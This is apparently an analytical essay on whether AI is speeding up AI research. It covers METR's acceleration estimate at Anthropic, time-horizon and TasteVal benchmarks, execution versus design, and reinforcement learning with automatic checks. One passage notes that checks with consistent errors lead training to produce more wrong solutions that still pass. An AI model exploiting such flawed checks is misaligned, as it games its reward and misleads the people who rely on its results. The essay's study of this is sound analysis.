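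Anthropic estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. A broad prompt leaves more of the method to Claude, so the increase may reflect some progress in design. However, Claude produced some of the ratings itself, and a person could still correct its choices along the way. Anthropic also weights each task by how long it takes people, so a ten-minute decision about which project to pursue counts for 1/240 as much as the 40 hours of work that follow.

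*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes METR's study of whether help from AI was making Anthropic's models improve faster. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

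Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI) that the team concluded capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (confidence interval about 1.3 to 3). The estimate from the index alone was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica reports that this estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models.

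The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even people who saw the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which might have shown whether human decisions were holding the agents back.

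### Why faster research doesn't identify the ability

A doubling in the rate of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Models improve partly because companies train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose better algorithms were responsible for a share *s* of the earlier growth, and training compute keeps growing as before. To double the total growth rate, algorithms have to improve faster by a factor of

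*m* = 1 + 1/*s*

This gives 3 if *s* is one half and 2.5 if *s* is two thirds, which matches Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3. Cotra then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about METR's result.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate at which algorithms improve is proportional to √(labour × compute). With the same compute, labour has to increase by a factor of *m*², or 4 to 9. Cotra raises this to about 10, because each further improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's employees informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, though such reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

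If Cotra's tenfold estimate were right, it would seem to imply that AI speeds up design as well as execution. By Brooks's formula, AI that helped only with execution could make researchers ten times as productive only if execution had been at least 90% of their work. If design had taken 30% of their time, such AI could make them at most 3.3 times as productive.

But this argument assumes that each result takes the same amount of design work, and faster execution can reduce that amount. A researcher who can test only one idea a week has to choose carefully. If agents can write and run the code for twenty, the researcher can try them all and keep whichever works, as long as there is enough compute. Research then goes faster even though neither the researcher nor the agent has become better at choosing. An agent with better judgment could also speed up research by avoiding experiments that were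 bound to fail, even if it wrote code no faster. The benchmark index would rise by the same amount in both cases.

The index also consists largely of tasks with clear answers, so it could rise quickly while models' ability to set goals hardly changed. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but similarly limited this claim to "verifiable tasks". It based the claim mainly on a benchmark in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. It thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development.

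### A randomised experiment on one task

The companies' records can't show how the same people would have done the same work with a weaker model. METR tried out an experiment that can measure the difference a model makes. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible, and eight hours of active human time to do it.

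People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. The experiment assigned models at random, so the better researchers couldn't all choose Fable 5, and nobody could save it for the tasks that suited it. This makes the experiment better evidence of cause and effect than the rising success rates at OpenAI, though it was a pilot with a single task.

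The 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with either model than without AI. It is also unrelated to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. Like TasteVal's compute multiplier, the 1.8 figure can make a slightly better result look like a large time saving.

The experiment also doesn't test goal setting, because METR had already decided that the script should run faster and how to measure its speed. In a company, someone would first have to decide whether the running time matters. If the script runs once a month overnight, a threefold improvement may be worth less than an hour of the researcher's time. Participants could choose how to make the script faster, but Fable 5 could have helped either by suggesting better optimisations or by implementing the participants' own ideas with fewer mistakes. To tell these apart, METR could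 record whether the participant or Fable 5 first proposed each change that made the script faster. It could also give all participants the same list of optimisations and see how much of the 1.8-fold advantage remained.

### Do agents do much worse at work than on benchmarks?

Naam uses company data to argue that benchmark time horizons are badly misleading about real work. He compares horizons at 80% success, taking the company data from OpenAI's November account and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. He estimates the benchmark horizons, which are METR's, from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this method, the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for agents inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google (about 9 minutes). The ratios fall to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google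 when he compares the companies' results with benchmark estimates for the same models.

These gaps are still very large, and real work does seem to be harder for agents than benchmarks suggest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) supports this with a separate test, in which Epoch AI gave six models, including these two, tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. But much of Naam's 33-fold gap could come from differences in how METR and the companies measure time and success.

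METR's human times are for people new to a project. In a small experiment by Kwa and colleagues, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. If OpenAI's classifier instead estimates how long a researcher who already knows the project would take, a difference of that size would reduce a 33-fold gap to about twofold to sevenfold.

The companies' definition of success can also be stricter. Benchmark instructions are supposed to contain everything the agent needs, but a researcher at work may forget to mention something and add it an hour later. OpenAI's November figures would not count the result as an unassisted success. In OpenAI's earlier data, more than half of the successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention. If that proportion still held in October, agents that succeeded alone at 35% of such tasks would have succeeded at over 70% when assisted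 successes are included.

The 80% threshold makes the comparison especially sensitive to tasks that no agent could finish alone, perhaps because it lacks permission to use a system or because the idea can't work. Naam addresses this objection in an addendum to his essay. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of ten hours and a success curve as steep as GPT-5's, which gives it an 80% horizon of two hours. If 15% of its tasks are impossible whatever their length, its 50% horizon falls by only a third, to 6.6 hours. But its 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes, because the agent now has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

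Fitting METR's success curve to the two rows of OpenAI's table shows that the choice of threshold also affects the trend. The calculation treats each row as tasks of a single length, 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon in October is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Its slow growth also agrees with his finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts predicted. But in the same data, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from the three to four months on METR's benchmark. The two trends differ because success became less dependent on task length. Relative to where they started, agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones,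 but they still failed at many tasks of moderate length.

The 80% results are also much less certain, because they lie far outside the range of the data. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. The changes in what researchers delegated also affect both trends.

Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours doesn't mean a company can safely hand over three days of work. His comparison is weaker evidence that agents improve much more slowly at real work, and it doesn't show that design is what holds them back. Missing information, lack of access and unclear standards can make an agent fail even when someone else has chosen the method.

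### Tracking each activity separately

Company data would be more informative if they separated the kinds of work that make up AI research. Epoch AI has developed a taxonomy for this, modelled on O*NET, a long-established system for classifying work. OpenAI used it in September to sort the work of its agents. Its six phases correspond roughly to the abilities that matter here:

| Phase | What it includes | Main ability |
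|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Goal setting |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Method design |
| Build | Code and datasets | Execution |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Execution |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | Method design and execution |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Mostly execution |

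OpenAI measured how many tokens its agents produced in each category of work. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and run monitoring grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

This fits the view that agents mostly execute, but tokens are a poor way to measure decisions. An agent might need 200,000 tokens to write and debug a data-processing program, but only 50 to recommend abandoning the project. Even if agents made every important decision at OpenAI, planning would probably account for a small share of their output. We also can't tell from the low share whether agents are bad at planning or researchers seldom ask them to do it.

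To track automation in each phase, a company could instead count decisions, recording who made each one and whether someone later reversed it. Because researchers choose which tasks to give agents, the company could also draw a random sample of tasks from every phase each month, including those researchers would normally keep for themselves. An agent and a person would each attempt the sampled tasks, and a senior researcher would compare the results without knowing whose they were. For the "Decide" phase, the agent might choose which of five projects should get more compute. Graders would sometimes disagree, as they did about the political science questions, but the company would at least learn how agents perform on decisions that nobody currently gives them.

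## Which ability is improving faster?

According to Faisal, METR's time horizon, a measure of execution, now doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found that TasteVal's compute multiplier, a measure of method design, doubles every 3.0 months. This doesn't necessarily mean method design is improving faster, because the time horizon measures hours of human work and the compute multiplier measures computing time saved. A doubling of one may be a much bigger gain than a doubling of the other. Other tests report the percentage of tasks passed, or how often a model beats an expert. There is no good estimate, in any unit, of a doubling time for goal setting.

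### Doubling times in different units

The same results can have very different doubling times depending on whether they are measured in hours or percentages. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares METR's time horizons with the percentage of METR's tasks that each model completed, and finds that the horizon doubles with roughly every 6 additional percentage points. Suppose a model completes 30% of the tasks and the horizon doubles every four months. The percentage then rises by 1.5 points a month, so it takes 20 months to double to 60%, and in that time the horizon doubles five times. After that the percentage can't double again, because it can't exceed 100%.

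Comparing the sizes of two improvements requires a scale on which equal steps always represent equal gains, as degrees Celsius do for temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI ability has this property. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but calling them 50% better would be silly.

Measuring AI ability in hours of human work may exaggerate progress. Lewis suggests that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in hours. The time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If each minute represented the same amount of ability, that one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined.

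The odds of winning are a more natural unit for win rates. A model that goes from winning a third of its comparisons to winning half has doubled its odds, from 1:2 to 1:1. However, the odds also depend on how reliably the graders recognise the better entry.

Design ability could also be measured in hours. Jaffe and Sherburn considered a time horizon for TasteVal but rejected it, partly because their tasks have continuous scores and no natural pass mark. A crude estimate is still possible if matching the best expert's final score counts as a pass. The best 2026 models match or beat that score on average, and the experts worked a median of 67 hours per attempt, so the models would have a horizon of roughly 67 hours on this kind of method design. That is longer than the work week in METR's November results, but the figure is probably too generous. METR asks people to finish as quickly as possible,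 whereas TasteVal's experts could keep looking for improvements until their computing budget ran out, and they may have reached most of their score in far less time.

### Two invented examples

Suppose we had a common unit, and an agent's horizon was eight hours for execution and one hour for design. Suppose also that the execution horizon doubles every four months, and the design horizon doubles every four months or every seven.

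| Months from now | Execution | Design, doubling every 4 months | Design, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 64 hours | 8 hours | 3.3 hours |
| 24 | 512 hours | 64 hours | 10.8 hours |

If both double every four months, execution always stays eight times ahead. Design needs three doublings to reach execution's current level, so it stays 12 months behind. But the gap in hours grows from 7 to 56 after one year and 448 after two. A chart of that gap would seem to show execution improving faster, even though both are improving at the same rate.

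If design doubles every seven months, the ratio grows as well. After *t* months it is

8 × 2^(*t*/4 − *t*/7)

which doubles every 1/(1/4 − 1/7) months, or about 9.3 months. The lag now depends on the level at which we measure it. Design reaches one hour 12 months after execution did, but it will reach eight hours 21 months later than execution and 64 hours 30 months later.

An experimenter would need to test many models or wait a long time to find out which of these worlds we live in. After six months, design would have reached 2.8 hours in one and 1.8 hours in the other, a factor of 1.6, whereas the top of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone was about 13 times the bottom.

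### The lag behind execution

Execution and design are measured in different units, so it is fairer to compare the dates when models reached expert level at each. This requires setting the expert level in the same way for both abilities and having results for enough models to tell when they reached it.

Only rough data are available. For execution, we can compare models with METR's professionals, whose time horizon Lewis puts at about 1.5 hours. OpenAI's o3 passed that in April 2025, with a time horizon of 110 minutes. For method design, GPT-5.2 had a compute multiplier of 0.28 in December 2025. If the multiplier doubled every three months, models would reach the experts' level of 1 five and a half months later, around the end of May 2026. That is roughly 13 months after o3 passed the professionals on execution.

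This number deserves little weight because the two human baselines differ. The METR figure describes typical contractors, and Lewis cites it as an example of a number people shouldn't take literally. TasteVal uses the best of at least two specialists on each task. If METR had also used the best person per task, models would have matched its baseline later, and the lag would be shorter.

SnyderBench allows a cleaner comparison, though between method design and goal setting, because the same graders judged the same proposals on both. Models' study designs overtook Snyder's around the start of 2026, but their questions were still less valuable than Snyder's in November. Goal setting was therefore at least ten months behind, and the lag was still growing.

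We can't tell how fast design is improving from a single lag, even an accurate one. In the invented examples, design reaches the one-hour level 12 months after execution does, whether design doubles every four months or every seven. To tell these rates apart, we would also need the lag at a higher level.

### The same tasks with and without a specification

A more direct method is to test several generations of models on a specified and an open version of the same tasks, and compare how fast the two scores rise. Any peculiarity of the tasks then affects both trends.

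Jaffe and Sherburn have preliminary data of this kind from the four TasteVal tasks on which they hid the metric. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 8 with the metric and about 9.5 without it. The experts always had the metric, but that doesn't distort this comparison, because both models are measured against the same expert results.

So the open version improved at least as fast, but two models and four tasks can't establish a trend. Opus 5.0 kept 49% of its multiplier without the metric, with a confidence interval of 19% to 104%, and the interval for Opus 4.5 was just as wide. Either version could have improved much faster than the other. Hiding the metric also removes both a precise goal and a quick check, so a difference in rates of improvement would not show which of them mattered.

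Two older results are also relevant. Kwa and colleagues found gains of 40 percentage points on both messier and tidier tasks, but the two groups contained different tasks. METR's study of maintainers applied different standards to the same work and found weak evidence that progress was slower by the maintainers' standard. ICAE-Bench could show which ability is improving faster, but so far it covers models from only one period.

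### Change per point of a general index

Suppose one test covers models from 2024 and another covers models from 2026, when everything was improving faster. Comparing progress per month would be unfair to the first. One can instead ask how much each ability improves for every point that models gain on a general index, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

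score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the scores together.

For method design, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier has doubled every 4.6 index points since GPT-5.2 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 8.8), compared with every 15.7 points before. Method design therefore began improving faster relative to the index, so a general speed-up in AI can't fully explain why the compute multiplier accelerated.

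A doubling every 3.0 months and every 4.6 points implies that the index rose by about 1.5 points a month. At that rate, an execution time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months doubles roughly every 5.5 points, which is well within the uncertainty of the 4.6. This conversion adds nothing to the comparison of 3.0 and 3.6 months, since both trends cover roughly the same period. The index would be more useful for SnyderBench, whose 19 models go back to GPT-3.5.

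The index is also biased toward the abilities its benchmarks test. Lewis notes that if Epoch AI adds difficult coding benchmarks, models that are good at coding gain points. Execution would then keep pace with the index largely because the index measures it, and any ability underrepresented in the benchmarks would seem to fall behind.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their 4.6 points into the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI might speed up its own development, in place of an assumption of about 8. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They had to assume that the parts of research taste they hadn't measured, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

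### The available evidence

The table lists the main measurements. "One date" means researchers have compared models from only one period, so we can't infer a rate of improvement. Some scores in the third column have no human result for comparison.

| Measure | Ability tested | Level relative to people | Trend | Models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Mostly execution | Tasks that take a newcomer about a work week | Doubles every 3 to 4 months | 26 in one reanalysis | Few measured human times for long tasks |
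| MirrorCode | Execution | 56% of rebuilding tasks | One date | Several | Agents can consult the original program |
| OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks | Mixed | 46% without help | Doubled in seven months | Changing | Researchers choose the tasks |
| FeatureBench | Execution, some method design | 12.5% of features | One date | At least 3 | One missed test fails the task |
| ICAE-Bench | Method design and execution | 38.2% of test cases | One date | At least 6 | Simulated user |
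| AgentSWE | Method design and execution | 31.6 out of 100 for editing | One date | 5 | Very noisy scores |
| SlopCodeBench | Software structure | Code about twice as eroded as human code | Better at OpenAI, slightly worse at Anthropic | 7 in the two series | Different scaffolds |
| TasteVal, compute multiplier | Method design | 2.3 times the best experts | Doubles every 3.0 months | 20 | Eight tasks, all quick to check |
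| TasteVal, final score | Method design | 1.14 times the best experts | Doubles every 14.6 months | 20 | The same eight tasks |
| InnovationEval | Inventing and building a method | 15% of a published gain | One date | 2 | One paper |
| SnyderBench, designs | Method design | Above Snyder since 2026 | Rising, from 9% wins for GPT-4 | 19 | Nobody carried out the studies |
| SnyderBench, questions | Goal setting | Below Snyder | No reliable rate | 19 | Graders disagree |
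| METR's evaluation-design task | Goal setting and method design | "Borderline above the bar" | Up from "clearly below" in a year | Several | Verbal grades |
| Scoring critiques of arguments | Judgment | Average loss 0.21, people about 0.15 | Anthropic's models fell from 0.36 to 0.22 in 18 months | 5 | One main rater |

Only the time horizon and TasteVal have both a numerical doubling time and a long series of models, and in both a program can score most or all of the work. On that kind of work, there is no good evidence that method design is improving more slowly than execution. The doubling time of 14.6 months from TasteVal's final scores is four times as long as 3.6 months, but this isn't good evidence of slower improvement, because final scores behave like the percentages in the earlier example. The time horizon would also look much slower on that kind of scale.

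The rate of improvement in execution is also uncertain. A commenter on the essay *METR Time Horizons* wrote that the 80% horizon seemed to return to its older, slower trend after o3, while the 50% horizon kept accelerating. METR describes the two trends as very similar. If the commenter is right, execution at the reliability an employer might want was improving more slowly in early 2026 than the headline figure indicates.

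For goal setting, the table gives performance levels, mostly below people's, and some signs of improvement, but no rate of improvement that we could compare with the other two.

### How benchmarks create or hide a gap

When a test has too few hard questions left, scores level off even if models keep improving. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answer key. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% to 44.7% in about a year. If the older test had measured execution and the newer one design, design would have appeared to be catching up fast simply because scores on its test could still rise.

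Time horizon estimates instead become erratic near the limit. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. At 3.6 months per doubling, going from 8 to 20 hours would take nearly five months. Longer tasks help reduce the uncertainty. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the upper bound for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour, paying someone to attempt a 160-hour task once would cost $8,000.

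Combining easy and hard tests can make progress seem to accelerate when it hasn't. METR's suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones, and a long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If an agent's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a chain of ten rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress on the steps would therefore look faster once models had moved on to the chains. Lewis found that METR's trend steepens in 2024, at about the point when models had finished the short tasks.

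The Epoch index sped up at about the same time, and *METR Time Horizons* treats this as evidence that the acceleration was real. Lewis replies that the index may have the same flaw, because many new reasoning benchmarks appeared in 2024 and separate models more sharply than the older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. If Lewis is right, the flaw mainly undermines the claim that execution sped up in 2024. It matters less for the current doubling time, since recent models all get their horizons from the longer tasks. It also cannot explain TasteVal's acceleration, which came more than a year later on a fixed set of eight tasks.

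Human baselines can also change. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in METR's human times. An error of that size barely affects the trend, but it amounts to about four months of progress, so the date on which models reached a work-week horizon is uncertain by at least that much in either direction. Changing the baseline between two editions of a test is worse, because it changes the trend. If experts in a future edition of TasteVal could use AI to design experiments and became twice as efficient, every model's multiplier would halve, hiding three months of progress at the current rate.

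Finally, people who build benchmarks usually want tasks that current models fail, so a new test starts with low scores whatever it measures. TasteVal, for example, reviewed trial runs and revised or discarded tasks that models might soon max out. Most of the software-design benchmarks in the table date from 2026, while many of METR's execution tasks are older, so part of the difference in level reflects when people wrote the tests.

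Selecting tasks in this way can also make scores rise when ability hasn't improved. Suppose a model has an even chance of passing each of 1,000 candidate tasks. The benchmark's makers run it once and keep the 500 or so tasks that it fails, so its score is zero. If they ran the same model again, it would pass about half of them. If they ran a slightly newer model instead, that jump would look like improvement, and it would inflate the benchmark's first-year rate of progress compared with later years. To avoid this, researchers could choose the tasks before running any model on them, then test old and new models together.

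## Why might execution improve faster, and would the gap last?

If execution improves faster than design, the most likely cause is how developers train their models. Much of the training uses tasks that a program can grade, and such programs are easier to write for execution than for design. People who accept this explanation still disagree about whether design will continue to lag, and whether "design" is the right name for the skill that lags.

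### Training with automatic checks

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, describe a reinforcement learning run that is simple enough to follow step by step. They work for Surge AI, the company that built the training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 programming tasks by repeating four steps:

1. The model attempts each task eight times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
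2. A program tests each result. Hidden tests cover the behaviour that the task asks for, and in tasks that change an existing project, other tests check that its old features still work.
3. Each attempt earns a reward equal to the share of the requested tests that it passes, or zero if it breaks an existing feature.
4. The training program compares each reward with the group's average and updates the model, so that better attempts become more likely and worse ones less likely.

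The comparison in the last step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a task has 12 requested tests. Two attempts break an old feature, two pass 3 tests, two pass 6 and two pass 9. The rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.375. The advantages are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so the model learns something even though no attempt passed all 12 tests.

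With all-or-nothing marking, the model would have learned nothing from these eight attempts, because they would all have got the same mark. If each attempt has a chance *q* of success, this happens with probability *q*⁸ + (1 − *q*)⁸. That is 43% when *q* is 10% and 66% when *q* is 5%, so the model learns least from the hardest tasks. Partial credit solves this problem, but someone first has to divide the goal into pieces that a program can test separately. The online shop could do that for its `clean_query` function, but for "make our site's search better" it would have to do the goal setting first.

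The check also has to be fast and cheap. Mehta and colleagues' run took 108 rounds of 128 attempts, or about 13,800 in total. The rounds had to run one after another, because each started from the model that the last one produced. If each check took three months, perhaps to see whether customers came back, the run would take 27 years, even if all the attempts in a round ran at once. If an expert spent an hour judging each attempt at $50 an hour, that would cost about $690,000.

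The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says that practice requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts, and rewards each attempt automatically. Without such an environment, a model has to learn a skill by imitation or by training on something else. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, adds that quick iteration explains why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

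Training can work with imperfect checks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training is robust to erroneous rewards, which makes sense if the errors are random. If a check is wrong 10% of the time at random, correct attempts still pass nine times as often as incorrect ones. Consistent errors are more dangerous, because if one kind of wrong solution always passes, training will make the model produce more of it.

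### Late verdicts and missing alternatives

Training can only reward what developers can measure before they update the model, and many consequences of a design appear later. In SlopCodeBench's code-search problem, for example, a program tied to Python can score as well at the first stage as one that leaves room for other languages. Orlanski and colleagues found that the average cost of a stage more than doubled from the first to the last, even though agents were changing a much smaller share of the program by then. Part of that increase may come from working on larger programs.

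A developer could instead reward the whole sequence of stages. With five stages, each reward would take roughly five times as much work to produce. It would also be a single number covering every design decision along the way, so it would give the model little indication of which decision caused a poor result.

It is less certain how much of the later trouble comes from design. In one of the sequences that Pan and colleagues studied, an agent made a mistake in how its program split text into lines. It reused the faulty code in the next task and failed that too, although it solved that second task when it started from the developers' code. When agents started from code that already failed an earlier test, they ended with every test passing only 1.9% of the time. The first task's tests could have caught these mistakes immediately, rather than months later. But the sequences contain only three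 changes, and poor structure may take longer to cause problems.

Another possible cause is the stage of training before this practice, when models learn from existing code. Finished code rarely shows which options its developers rejected. The shop's code may show that search compares three-letter fragments, but not that the team also tried searching by meaning and found it too slow. A model can learn from this code how to write such a feature, but not why the team chose it. This explanation is speculative, and design documents and public discussions do preserve some of the missing reasoning. Tan and colleagues' small model became much better at choosing between proposals after training on maintainers' past choices. Goedecke suspects that similar gaps in training contribute to agents' poor choices when they design software that uses language models.

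### The case for a lasting gap

More computing power wouldn't remove these obstacles. A company can run a million coding attempts overnight, but it still has to wait a year to see that year's maintenance costs. Some experiments are too expensive to repeat often, such as training a large model to see whether an idea that worked on a small one still works. When judges disagree about which research questions are valuable, a model rewarded according to their opinions may learn their tastes rather than how to ask better questions.

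ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, built a model of AI research that separates two parts of research taste. "Transfer" is the share of a small experiment's gain that remains at full scale, and researchers can measure it by running the larger experiment. "Validity" is how well the measured gain corresponds to what people actually want, such as a more useful model. This is much harder to measure, partly because it requires testing in the real world. ronbodkin assumes that AI's taste for transfer improves by 3 standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace, and its taste for validity by only 0.5. If these are standard deviations of skill among human researchers, 3 would take a model from the middle of the field to the top 0.1%, whereas 0.5 would take it only to the top 31%.

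With those rates, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in February 2029. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations a year, the date moves to June 2027. This suggests that even a sixfold difference in rates might delay such AI by only 20 months, because progress elsewhere speeds up the whole process. The rate of 0.5 for validity is an assumption, so the calculation isn't evidence that validity improves slowly.

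The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives a reason to expect a longer delay. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI, but they still have to do the work between those pieces, which is essential and hard to formalise. He points to software companies where AI already writes nearly all the code. They release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have benefited. He also argues that a rise in productivity is easy to see, whereas real scientific progress becomes clear only in retrospect. An AI company could therefore train its models toward the wrong target for years without noticing. However, what is hard to formalise can change as models improve, so today's division of work between people and AI doesn't show what it will be in a few years.

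### Todd's case against it

Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (2026) that people confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, but thinks it is probably still improving fast at them.

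Todd gives examples from many fields. On a benchmark of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. In side-by-side comparisons of creative writing, people have steadily come to prefer newer models. On the dataset of rated philosophical arguments, if the trend since 2023 continues, models would match human experts in the first half of 2028.

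Other examples are less convincing. Todd notes that AI generated more than a quarter of the text in about 20% of books in 2026, but publishers and authors may use AI because it is cheap. Todd also cites TasteVal as evidence about research taste, but a program can score its tasks within minutes. The legal and philosophical results are better evidence because the judgments involved are harder to automate. These results show rapid improvement from a low level, as Todd describes.

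Todd also argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, and that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. Partial scores can also help. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes giving the same research-reproduction task to 12 models released over three years. Measuring partial progress would have shown years earlier that a seemingly sudden new ability was part of a steady trend.

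Developers might get quick rewards for slow tasks by using old cases. They could show a model a software project as it stood in 2020, ask which parts would cause trouble, and mark the answer against what happened by 2026. But if the model proposes a different design from the one people chose, nobody knows how it would have turned out.

Todd expects four more years of current trends to produce AI that is superhuman at many tasks that are hard to verify. It could happen much sooner if researchers discover algorithms that learn from fewer examples. Finding such an algorithm is probably itself a verifiable task, so Todd thinks it could take as little as a year. Such an algorithm might not be enough, because a model that learns efficiently still needs examples, and for some goals nobody agrees on which examples are good.

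### Does checkable practice improve other work?

Todd's remaining argument is that training on checkable tasks also improves performance on others. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base. They kept the training method and the number of prompts the same, but varied the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came either from a rule-based verifier, which rewarded only correct final answers, or from a reward model trained on people's preferences, which scored whole responses without seeing a correct answer.

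| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths prompts, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths prompts, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Maths training also improved conversation, producing just under half of the gain from chat training on AlpacaEval 2 and about 70% on Arena-Hard. But the benefit seems limited, since another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable prompts from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Yin and colleagues also found that chat training improved maths almost as much as maths training did. They tested small models on single responses, with other models judging the conversations, so their results may not apply to large agents working on long projects.

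Carry-over also varies by model and subject. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on maths always improved maths, but on many other tasks, a Qwen model and a Gemma model given the same training data diverged, with one improving and the other getting worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on other subjects improved performance on puzzles little or not at all, even though puzzles have checkable answers.

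Mehta and colleagues' programming results are more encouraging. After training, their model solved 5 of the 20 tasks in the SWE-Marathon benchmark, up from 1, even though the training included nothing like the benchmark. The tasks involve building complete systems, which can take experts up to 400 hours. The researchers compared attempts before and after training and found better working habits. One task was to write a program that decompresses files, without any compressed files to test it on. The trained model first wrote a compressor to make its own test files.

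That habit would help a designer who has no ready-made check. But SWE-Marathon supplies detailed requirements, and the model never had to decide whether anyone needed the program. None of these studies measured whether practice with automatic checks makes models better at setting goals, the improvement that matters most for designing systems autonomously.

### Rewards from rubrics and model judges

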